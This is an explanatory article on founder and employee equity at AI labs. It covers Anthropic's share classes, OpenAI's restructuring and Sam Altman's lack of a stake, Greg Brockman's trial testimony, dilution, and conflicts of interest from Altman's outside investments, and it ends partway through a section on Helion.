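# Founder ownership and equity at AI labs

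## What it means to own part of an AI lab

The leaders of AI labs own very different amounts of their companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has no direct stake in the company; NDTV Profit reported that his wealth comes largely from investments elsewhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, kept about 237 million shares when the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares were worth a little under $20 billion at the initial public offering price of $83, and about $29 billion at the record price of $122.18 that CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported for 3 December.

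Both men help decide how quickly their companies train new systems and when to release them, so it matters what they stand to gain. But "owns a stake" can mean several things. Even Amodei's figure is only "on paper", meaning that it is a share price multiplied by a number of shares, and nobody has paid that sum. It changes with the share price. On 25 November, eight days before the record, the shares traded at $73.85 and the same holding was worth about $17.5 billion.

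### What a share carries

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on whatever value remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Shareholders collect that value as dividends, or by selling their shares to someone who expects future profits. Because shareholders are paid last, they can lose everything they invested, but there is no limit on what they can gain.

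A shareholder's vote gives mostly indirect power over a company. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, and otherwise vote only on a few large matters such as a merger. Whoever can elect most of the directors therefore has the most control.

A company can separate shareholders' financial claim on the company from their voting power by issuing different classes of shares. Anthropic has done this more thoroughly than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes five classes.

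| Class | Who holds it | Claim on value | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
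| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google are among the holders of Anthropic's Class N shares. They can profit from the company but ordinarily have no say in who sits on its board. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain a vote.

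Having five classes of stock is unusual, but having two is common. In what is usually called dual-class stock, a small group, typically the founders, keeps most of the votes while the public buys most of the shares. Founders often do this with supervoting shares, which carry more votes each than ordinary shares. Lichtenberg cited figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

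### How founders and staff come to hold equity

Founders usually get their shares at the start, when the company is worth very little and they can buy a large part of it for a token sum. Almost all of a founder's later fortune comes from those first shares. Founders who stay on may receive more stock or options as pay. Amodei earned nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Such awards make up little more than 1% of the holding the prospectus lists for each Anthropic founder.

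Someone who joins later cannot buy in at the founders' price, so companies offer alternatives such as stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. According to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each*, Anthropic's employees held options with an average price of $2.91. With the shares at $83, a typical option was worth about $80. An RSU is a promise of a share once set conditions are met, and the employee normally pays nothing for it.

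Options and RSUs behave differently when the share price falls. Suppose one employee had received an option to buy a share at $83 and another an RSU, both on the day Anthropic set its offering price. A week later, at the low of $73.85, exercising the option would have gained nothing, because anyone could buy the share for less on the market. The RSU would still have been worth $73.85. Because an option rewards only a rise above its fixed price, its holder has more reason to want growth and less reason to fear a loss than an RSU holder does.

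Awards of both kinds normally vest, meaning that the holder comes to own them over time. A common schedule at American start-ups lasts four years. Nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the award does, and the rest vests in equal monthly portions. An engineer with an award of 48,000 shares would own 12,000 after a year and 1,000 more each month. If she left after eighteen months, she would keep 18,000 and lose the other 30,000. Vesting is meant to make people stay, but it also means that an employee who resigns in protest may lose much of her award.

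Vested equity is not cash. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic's option holders had $119 billion in paper gains, of which about $73 billion had vested. Eastern Eye pointed out that they might still have to exercise the options, pay tax and find an opportunity to sell.

US filings report "beneficial ownership", which includes shares that a person owns or can vote and options they could exercise within 60 days. Anthropic's prospectus lists about 9.5 million shares for Krishna Rao, its finance chief. According to Financial Express, he held 153,960 of them, and the rest were options.

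### Dilution, and a percentage of what

Suppose a founder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares, or 20%. The company then issues 25 new shares to an investor. The founder has sold nothing and still has 20 shares, but there are now 125 in total, so she owns 16%. This fall in a holder's percentage is called dilution.

Whether dilution makes her poorer depends on what the company received for the new shares. Suppose the company was worth $100 million, or $1 million a share, and the investor paid full price. The company now has an extra $25 million and is worth $125 million, so her 16% is worth $20 million, the same as before. If the company had given the 25 shares away, the original $100 million would be split across 125 shares, and her stake would drop to $16 million. Real cases tend to fall in between, since investors bargain over the price and staff earn their awards through work. Her share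 of the votes shrinks to 16% either way, assuming one vote per share, which is one reason founders who care about control ask for a special class of stock. New stock cannot dilute Anthropic's Class F share, for example.

Promised shares raise the same question before the company issues them. If the company in the example had 100 shares and had also granted its staff 25 options, the founder would own 20% of the existing shares but 16% on a fully diluted basis, which counts all options and promised shares as if they had already been issued. Both figures are correct, and a newspaper might report either.

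Amodei's stake ranges from about 1.3% to 3.2%, depending on how it is measured. After the listing he held 3.2% of Class A shares, down from 3.6%. He sold only about 1.4% of his shares in the offering, so nearly all of the fall came from growth in the number of Class A shares. Class A has 49.9% of the general votes, so his holding carried 1.6% of them. Anthropic's market value of $1.27 trillion at the first day's close implies about 13 billion shares of all kinds, of which he held roughly 1.8%. The fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offering price implies about 18 billion shares, which puts his stake at about 1.3%. The last two percentages are approximate because they are calculated from published prices and valuations. None of these four percentages includes his say over the founders' Class F share.

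Mixing share counts can mislead even a careful reader. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported that the debut briefly pushed Anthropic's valuation above $2 trillion and that it "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close". Those figures imply a fall of more than a third, but the share price fell only about 16%, from a high of $115.10 to a close of $97.17. A switch between share counts would explain the difference. At the day's high, 18 billion shares would be worth just over $2 trillion, and at the close, about 13 billion would be worth $1.27 trillion.

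### The legal forms of a lab

The company's legal form also affects what an owner can expect from a stake, because it determines whose interests the directors must serve.

In an ordinary company under the law of Delaware, where many large American businesses incorporate, directors must work for the long-term benefit of the stockholders. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that they may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. The duty is strictest when the company is being sold, when directors must seek the highest value reasonably available for stockholders. This is the Revlon rule, named after the case that established it.

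A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is also a for-profit company, and its shares can rise in value and pay dividends like any others, but its directors have a different duty. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and looking after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. Delaware created the form in 2013 and made it easier to adopt in 2020, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In July 2026 the state's Court of Chancery held for the first time that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not maximise stockholder value, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's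 *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The form therefore gives directors real room to turn down money, but it gives the public much less power, because section 365 also states that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit. A member of the public cannot use Anthropic's purpose to claim a duty from its board.

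OpenAI is the main example of a company governed by a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and those who run it may not share out its surplus. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explained that, under the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit business, which became a PBC named OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board through special voting rights. It has this power without owning the most shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation held 26% of the equity, with a warrant for more if the company reached a valuation milestone, while The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* put Microsoft's share at about 27%. Critics dispute whether the nonprofit got enough.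 Transformer cited the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair price for what it gave up would have left it with more than half of the shares. Not For Private Gain's *November update* acknowledged that the Foundation's approval rights extend to halting the release of a model, but suggested that the way OpenAI used the structure might matter more than its legal terms.

Some labs are units of a larger listed company. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Meta develops its models in-house, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. Nobody can buy a share in Google DeepMind alone. Its staff receive Alphabet stock, whose price also depends on advertising and cloud computing, so a breakthrough or disaster in the lab has only a limited effect on their wealth. Shareholders' voting power is in the parent company. The value of a lab head's stake in the lab depends on how much of the parent they own and how much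 of the parent's value comes from the lab.

### Four things that get confused

Public debate about AI executives' wealth mixes up direct equity, indirect exposure, outside investments and voting power. A hypothetical lab helps show the differences. It is worth $10 billion and has 100 million shares, so each share is worth $100.

Direct equity is a stake in the lab itself, held as shares or as rights to receive shares. A chief executive who owns 2 million shares worth $100 each has $200 million at stake, and she gains another $200 million if the lab doubles in value.

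Now suppose she owns no shares in the lab but has 1% of a venture capital fund that owns 5% of it. Her indirect exposure is 0.05% of the lab, or $5 million. She can truthfully say that she holds no shares in it, but she still gains when it grows. Similarly, because Google holds Anthropic stock, a Google DeepMind researcher with Alphabet shares has a very small interest in a competitor's success.

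Outside investments are stakes in other businesses, many of which have no bearing on the lab. They matter when the lab does business with one of those companies. Suppose the chief executive owns 10% of a power company, and the lab agrees to pay it $100 million more than the electricity is worth. Ignoring tax, her share of the power company's gain is $10 million. If she also owned 2% of the lab, her share of its loss would be $2 million, so she would come out $8 million ahead on a deal that is bad for the lab. Direct equity ties a leader's wealth to the lab's value, but an outside investment can create a conflict of interest by letting her profit at the lab's expense.

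Voting power is the fraction of votes a person can cast or direct, and it can differ from their financial stake. If the chief executive's 2 million shares carry 50 votes each and the other 98 million shares carry one each, she has 100 million of the 198 million votes. She can choose the board, although 98% of any gain or loss goes to the other shareholders. A trustee with the right to appoint directors could have as much control without owning any shares, and would be no richer if the lab doubled in value.

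## A chief executive without equity: Sam Altman at OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so at first none of its founders could own any of it. They included Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has a stake worth tens of billions of dollars, while Altman has almost no equity. The difference goes back to 2018 and 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that people could own part of.

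### From donations to capped profits

The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave only about $97 million from 2016 through 2018, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax filings. In 2018 OpenAI spent $51.5 million and took in $50 million. Researchers were expensive, and Sutskever alone earned $1.9 million in 2016. As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not sell shares to investors or offer them to staff.

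In 2017 the founders discussed adding a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. In a September 2017 email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit, Sutskever wrote for himself and Brockman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman. He asked whether artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, was really Altman's main motivation. Musk left the board in February 2018.

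In March 2019, OpenAI announced what it called a "capped-profit" company, a limited partnership controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

Suppose an early investor put in $10 million for a right to 1% of the company's payouts, capped at $1 billion. If the company paid out $50 billion, she would keep her full 1%, or $500 million. If it paid out $400 billion, her 1% would come to $4 billion, of which she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $3 billion. She would receive nothing more once total payouts passed $100 billion.

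The cap was meant to weaken the incentive to pursue an enormous fortune, but it took effect only after someone had made one. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would also rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 250 times after five years and more than 600 times after ten.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman, who became chief executive that year, has cited this rule as his original reason for going without equity. He told the All-In podcast in May 2024 that the board needed a majority of disinterested directors. The rule did require some directors to go without equity, but it did not require the chief executive to be one of them, and Brockman,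 who was also a director, took a stake.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Altman's lack of a stake became widely known on 16 May 2023, when he testified about AI regulation to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance, had no equity in OpenAI, and did the job because he loved it.

By September 2024 OpenAI was planning to become a more conventional company, no longer controlled by its nonprofit, and Reuters reported that Altman would receive equity for the first time. Bloomberg put the stake under discussion at 7%. Investors were then negotiating to buy in at a valuation of about $150 billion, which would have made 7% worth about $10.5 billion.

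At a staff meeting the next day, Altman denied that there was a plan to give him a giant stake, according to CNBC. He and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that investors had raised concerns about his lack of equity. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said that directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would be good for the company, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. These statements are consistent if the board was considering a grant but had not settled its size. Fortune (2024) reported in November, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI had discussed giving him a stake as part of the conversion.

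OpenAI then dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, and when it completed a different restructuring in October 2025, Altman got no shares.

### Who received what in October 2025

The recapitalisation, as OpenAI called it, replaced the capped rights to profit with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation. OpenAI and Microsoft announced the resulting stakes on 28 October 2025, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion.

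| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |
| Sam Altman, directly | None | None |

The last row follows from how the exchange worked. People who held capped rights exchanged them for shares, and Altman held no capped rights. The board would have had to award him new shares to give him a stake.

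The caps disappeared for everyone who did hold rights. The early investor in the example could now keep the whole $4 billion from a $400 billion payout. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in return for its 26% and the warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The old claim would have been worth nothing if total payouts stayed too low for the caps to apply, but it might have been worth more than the 26% stake if OpenAI came to earn trillions.

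The Foundation valued what it received in its tax filing for 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of that year, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It had begun the year with about $14 million.

### What "no equity" covers

Altman holds no shares in his own name but has some indirect exposure. In a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October 2026, he described "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment, but gave no figure (reported in Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). OpenAI had earlier said on its website that a Y Combinator fund made a small investment before Altman worked at OpenAI full-time, and that this was his only interest in the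 company.

Even a tiny stake in OpenAI can be worth a lot of money. If Altman's share of the fund's holding came to one ten-thousandth of the company, a hypothetical figure, it would be worth about $85 million at the $852 billion valuation that investors put on OpenAI in early 2026. His real share may be much smaller. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, later criticised him for telling the senators that he had no equity without mentioning the fund. Altman's answer was accurate about shares he owned directly, but it could have misled a senator who wanted to know whether he would gain from OpenAI's growth.

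Altman's pay is small for the head of a company of this size. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which he signed in November 2025, lists $65,638 in reportable pay and $48,036 in other compensation, for a total of $113,674. Other compensation typically covers benefits such as health insurance and retirement contributions. Several news reports in 2026 gave his pay as about $76,000 a year, which is the total for 2023. Taylor and two other outside directors received $140,000 each in 2024.

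The filings go back to 2016, and the table adds together every kind of pay that OpenAI and its related organisations reported for three of the founders.

| Year | Altman | Brockman | Sutskever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $0 | $181,000 | $1,912,000 |
| 2017 | $0 | $271,000 | $763,000 |
| 2018 | $0 | $183,000 | $191,000 |
| 2019 | $28,000 | $72,000 | $288,000 |
| 2020 | $64,000 | $151,000 | $339,000 |
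| 2021 | $67,000 | $74,000 | $295,000 |
| 2022 | $74,000 | $114,000 | $335,000 |
| 2023 | $76,000 | $85,000 | $322,000 |
| 2024 | $114,000 | $264,000 | $120,000 |

These figures are poor evidence of who owns what. In 2023 Brockman earned only about $9,000 more than Altman, so their pay alone would suggest that the two men were in much the same position. Nonprofits use this form to report taxable pay and benefits, so a stake that has grown by billions need not appear there if its owner has not sold any of it. Altman's low salary is therefore no evidence that he lacks equity. The evidence for that is his own repeated statements, some of them to Congress, and statements by OpenAI.

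In the spring of 2026 the website Celebrity Net Worth published a screenshot of a leaked document that it described as OpenAI's cap table, the list of who owns how much of a company. Beside Altman's name, the entries for his percentage and its value were both "TBD" ("to be determined"). The site took this to mean that he owned nothing yet but would receive a large award later. No reliable source has confirmed that the document is genuine. Even if it is, "TBD" could mean that the board was still discussing an award, or it could be a placeholder added because a chief executive would be expected to have a row in the table.

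Altman is nevertheless rich from his outside investments, some of them in companies that do business with OpenAI. Fortune estimated in 2024 that he was worth at least $2 billion.

### Brockman's stake and the trial

The public learned from a lawsuit how much the other founders might own. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had enriched themselves and abandoned the charitable mission he had funded. He sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, and Brockman testified on 4 May.

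Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That is about 3.5% of the company at the $852 billion valuation. He received the equity in 2018, well before ChatGPT, and took no part in the board's vote on it, according to the Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit over nonprofit* (2026). Founders of ordinary start-ups also pay next to nothing for their shares, but Musk complained that OpenAI had not been an ordinary start-up and that donors had paid for the early work.

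Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to show that Brockman had been thinking about money by reading from a journal Brockman kept in 2017, when the founders were arguing over the for-profit company: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman replied that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission". Musk's side also relied on an entry from that autumn, in which Brockman worried that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would be a lie if they converted a few months later.

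Brockman wrote the journal for himself, which makes it better evidence of his motives than most of what people say about theirs. It shows that he was thinking about a personal fortune while helping to decide what kind of organisation OpenAI should be, but it cannot show how much this influenced him. OpenAI also needed far more money than donors were giving, and someone with no interest in becoming rich could have reached the same decision. Brockman was less convincing when asked whether his stake would be worth significantly more after OpenAI listed on the stock market. He answered, "I'm not sure how those two are connected." A listing does not create value by itself, but it lets holders sell, and companies usually list when they expect investors to pay more.

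Brockman's testimony also revealed a financial tie to Altman. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reported that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share, then worth $10 million, of the family office that manages Altman's personal investments. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, heard of the arrangement from Altman and warned Musk by email that it would give Brockman "greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. When Musk's lawyers asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman, he said he did not know that he would put it quite like that.

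Altman had no equity that could sway his decisions about OpenAI, but the nonprofit board responsible for supervising him included Brockman, who had received $10 million from him. Brockman's stake in OpenAI and his share of Altman's family office each gave him a reason to want Altman's plans to succeed. Musk's lawyers argued that such incentives had led Brockman to back the move to a for-profit company.

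Brockman also admitted that he had once planned to give $100,000 to the nonprofit but never did. The sum is trivial compared with his stake, but the admission helped Molo portray him as someone who had taken a great deal out of a charity and put nothing in. That portrayal leaves out his work at the company, which he told the court he and thousands of colleagues had built through "blood, sweat and tears".

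Sutskever's stake is harder to establish. He left OpenAI in 2024 to start a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence, and confirmed in an October 2025 deposition for the case that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Celebrity Net Worth put it at between $30 billion and $35 billion but gave no source. That estimate may be right, since Sutskever was as central to the early company as Brockman was, but it is less reliable than the figure Brockman gave under oath.

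The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 19 May 2026), and the founders and employees kept their shares. The jurors ruled on Musk's legal claims, not on whether $30 billion was a reasonable reward for someone who helped to found a charity.

### Altman's reasons, then and now

Altman used to say he held no equity in OpenAI because the board needed directors without a stake, and because he already had enough money and liked the work. Since the trial, he has mostly described not having equity as a mistake.

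Altman told Vanity Fair that going without equity had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way. He said he used to be very motivated by money and still liked nice things, but there was nothing more he wanted to buy, so he wished he had simply taken the stock. He seems to mean that the money would have changed little in his life, while refusing it made people look for a hidden motive.

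Mark Guiducci, who conducted the interview, then asked whether he did the job for power. Altman said that this "would be closer to true", adding that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world and wanted to leave a mark. Vanity Fair disclosed that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI.

The remark weakens the inference that many people drew from his lack of shares. A leader with no equity does not get richer when the company ships a product early, so he has one less reason to rush. But he may still want OpenAI to be first, because being first makes his job more important. Sutskever asked about the same motive in 2017, when OpenAI had no equity. Altman has not needed shares to keep his position, either. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, some 700 employees threatened to resign, and he was back within days. The podcaster Raj Shamani cited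 that number to him in an interview covered by Infobae, an Argentine news site. Many of those employees did own equity, which would have lost value if the company had fallen apart.

Altman also told Shamani that having no stake had been a mistake. He said he had made the choice for reasons that seemed good at the time, but it had confused people because it fit so poorly with the usual reasons for founding a company.

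Altman discussed his lack of equity again at The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, in a joint appearance with Brockman. The interviewer asked whether the gap between their holdings could strain their relationship, and both played down the risk. Brockman said he had urged Altman to take equity when they were setting up the company, and called it one of the few things they had disagreed on. "I should have listened to Greg," Altman said, according to NDTV Profit. He added that nobody could look at his years of running OpenAI and doubt his commitment.

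That last comment answers a different criticism from the one he faced in 2023, when people wondered whether he was secretly in it for the money. Investors worry that a chief executive with no shares might not care enough about the value of theirs. By expressing regret that he took no equity, Altman addresses both concerns. It would also make it easier for the board to give him a stake before OpenAI listed, if it wanted to. There is no public evidence that this is his reason for saying it. He was already telling interviewers in 2024, long before a listing was close, that he wished he had taken some equity so that he could stop answering the question.

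### Whether he will get a stake

No grant to Altman had become public by early December 2026. During the trial, Celebrity Net Worth had predicted that the board would give him a large retroactive award once the case ended. It reasoned that giving him billions while Musk was accusing the founders of looting a charity would have helped Musk in court. That is a plausible explanation for the delay, but at DealBook six months after the verdict, Altman still spoke as if he had missed his chance at equity.

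An initial public offering would make the question of Altman's equity harder to put off. OpenAI submitted preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, as Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* reported on the 9th. It later ruled out listing that year, citing safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. In November Brockman said he thought the company could go public in 2027. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reported that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and struggling to get as much as it had first wanted.

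Giving Altman equity would be far more expensive now than in 2024. The 7% stake that Bloomberg reported that year would have been worth $10.5 billion then, but would be worth $87.5 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. If OpenAI issued new shares for it, everyone else's stake would shrink by 7%, so a 10% holder would drop to 9.3%, with no new cash to offset the loss. Even a 1% stake would be worth $12.5 billion. If Altman received that as restricted stock units vesting over four years, OpenAI would have to record an expense of about $3.1 billion a year. That is about 6% of the $50 billion in annualised revenue OpenAI had reached by the end of September, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*.

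Stock options would be cheaper for the other shareholders. Suppose the board gave Altman options on 1% of the company at a price matching the $1.25 trillion valuation. If OpenAI rose to $2 trillion, he would gain about $7.5 billion, ignoring dilution. If it never rose above $1.25 trillion, he would gain nothing. Options could not put the two founders on an equal footing, because Brockman, whose shares cost him nothing, would still be very rich in that case.

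The timing would also affect who gets a say. Before a listing, the board of OpenAI Group could approve an award. The Foundation, a charity, appoints that board, and Altman, as a director, would be expected to stay out of the vote, as Brockman says he did in 2018. OpenAI would then have to describe the award in its prospectus, so investors could consider it before buying shares. After a listing, US exchange rules generally require shareholders to approve any new stock plan for staff, although a company can avoid a fresh vote by making the award under a plan it adopted before it went public.

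## Outside investments and conflicts of interest

Altman has invested in some companies that do business with OpenAI. During the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine of them. Altman's holdings in these nine were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He can therefore gain or lose from OpenAI's deals with these companies, even though he owns no OpenAI shares directly.

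### Actual conflicts, potential conflicts and misconduct

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a decision-maker's private interest could sway a decision made for others, whether or not it does. A head teacher whose brother bids to repair the school roof has a conflict before she opens the bids, and she still has one if she picks the best bid.

A conflict of interest is potential until a decision affects the private interest, at which point it becomes actual. Altman's investment in Helion Energy, a Washington State company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, began as a potential conflict. He testified that he first invested in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI as a research group that had no need for a power plant. The conflict became actual in late 2022, when he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, because OpenAI then had to decide whether to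 deal with a company he partly owned.

An executive with a conflict of interest commits misconduct by, for example, hiding the interest from the board or using the job to get a price that no one else would pay. Many executives have conflicts and do neither. Boards sometimes accept a conflict because the connection is useful, and Altman knew Helion's founders and technology better than most customers would. The board then tries to let the company use his knowledge without letting his interest decide the outcome.

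### Recusal, independent review and fair-price checks

If a lab's chief executive owns 30% of a power company and the lab is considering buying electricity from it, she should first tell the board what she owns, in enough detail for the directors to work out what she would gain from the deal. The other safeguards depend on this disclosure, since directors cannot guard against an interest they do not know about.

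She then recuses herself, meaning she steps out of the decision. Full recusal means she does not propose the purchase, brief the staff who assess it, negotiate, see the lab's bargaining position or vote. A narrower recusal might cover only the final approval. By then other people have usually settled on the seller and the rough size of the deal, so a chief executive who steps out only at the end may already have had most of her influence.

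In an independent review, the board hands the decision to directors who have no stake in the power company and do not depend on the chief executive. The review works only if these directors can refuse the deal and hire their own advisers. One weakness is that the employees who analyse the deal normally report to the chief executive and may know what she wants.

The reviewers also check the price. They can compare it with what other suppliers charge or what the seller's other customers pay, or commission an outside valuation. This is easy for office rent but hard for fusion power, which nobody has sold commercially yet. A price check also doesn't establish whether the lab needed the electricity.

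In the strictest cases, such as a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder that no independent group approved, Delaware courts may require the defendants to prove "entire fairness", which means a fair process ("fair dealing") and a fair price.

### How a stake in the lab changes the pull

Suppose the lab pays that power company $100 million more than the electricity is worth. The chief executive owns 30% of the power company, so her gain or loss, ignoring tax, depends on how much of the lab she owns.

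| Her stake in the lab | Her share of the lab's loss | Her share of the seller's gain | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 | $30 million | $30 million gain |
| 5% | $5 million | $30 million | $25 million gain |
| 30% | $30 million | $30 million | None |
| 40% | $40 million | $30 million | $10 million loss |

A 5% stake is very large in a company the size of OpenAI, but it removes only a sixth of a founder's incentive to have the lab overpay a seller she owns 30% of. It does more to discourage waste. Suppose the lab spends $100 million on something it cannot use, which cost the seller $90 million to make. She gains $3 million from her share of the seller's profit but loses $5 million through her 5% stake in the lab, so she has a reason to stop the deal.

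A seller can also benefit when the lab pays a fair price, because investors may value a young company more highly after it signs a large contract. If the contract adds $1 billion to the seller's valuation, a lab chief executive who owns 30% of the seller becomes $300 million richer on paper, at no loss to the lab. Directors who checked only the price would approve the deal, and they might be right to, but the chief executive would have had a strong reason to want it even if the lab didn't need it.

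### Altman's portfolio

Altman invested in start-ups for years before he ran OpenAI full-time, and he continued after he became chief executive. The Information put the number of his investments at around 400, many of them made through Hydrazine Capital, a venture firm he founded that also invests money for others. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) reported that Hydrazine launched its fourth fund in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

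The Wall Street Journal valued Sam Altman's holdings at $2.8 billion or more in 2024, according to Quartz. In June 2026 the Journal identified more than 80 companies in his portfolio, at least ten of which had made deals with OpenAI or were discussing them, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how complete either figure is, because private investors do not have to publish a list of their holdings.

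The court list is the best evidence because it came from disclosures in the case. Five of its nine companies show how much the conflicts vary.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helion | Fusion power | About $1.7 billion | Agreements on future electricity |
| Stripe | Payments software | $633 million | Commercial deal |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Commercial deal |
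| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit | Social media | Sold (over $600 million at its 2024 listing) | $200 million data deal |

The other four were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff; Humane, which made an AI device; Software Applications, an AI software maker; and Formation Bio, a drug developer.

The size of a contract is a poor measure of the conflict of interest it creates. OpenAI's deal with Cerebras was worth $10 billion, but if it had doubled Cerebras's value, Altman would have gained only $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his fortune, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion. His Helion stake was worth about two-fifths of that fortune, so even a modest agreement with Helion could matter a great deal to him.

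Altman has also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit from JPMorgan and used the money to make further investments, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarised a Journal investigation of April 2026. Such a loan can let a borrower raise more cash when the shares rise in value, without selling any. If a bank lends a fifth of the shares' value, a rise from $1 billion to $3 billion increases the amount he can borrow from $200 million to $600 million. A fall can force him to repay or pledge more. The report did not identify the shares, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's deals affected how much he could borrow.

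### The Helion proposal

Altman put $375 million into Helion in 2021, which Axios (2024) described as his largest personal investment. GeekWire reported that he confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of the company. He had chaired its board since 2015.

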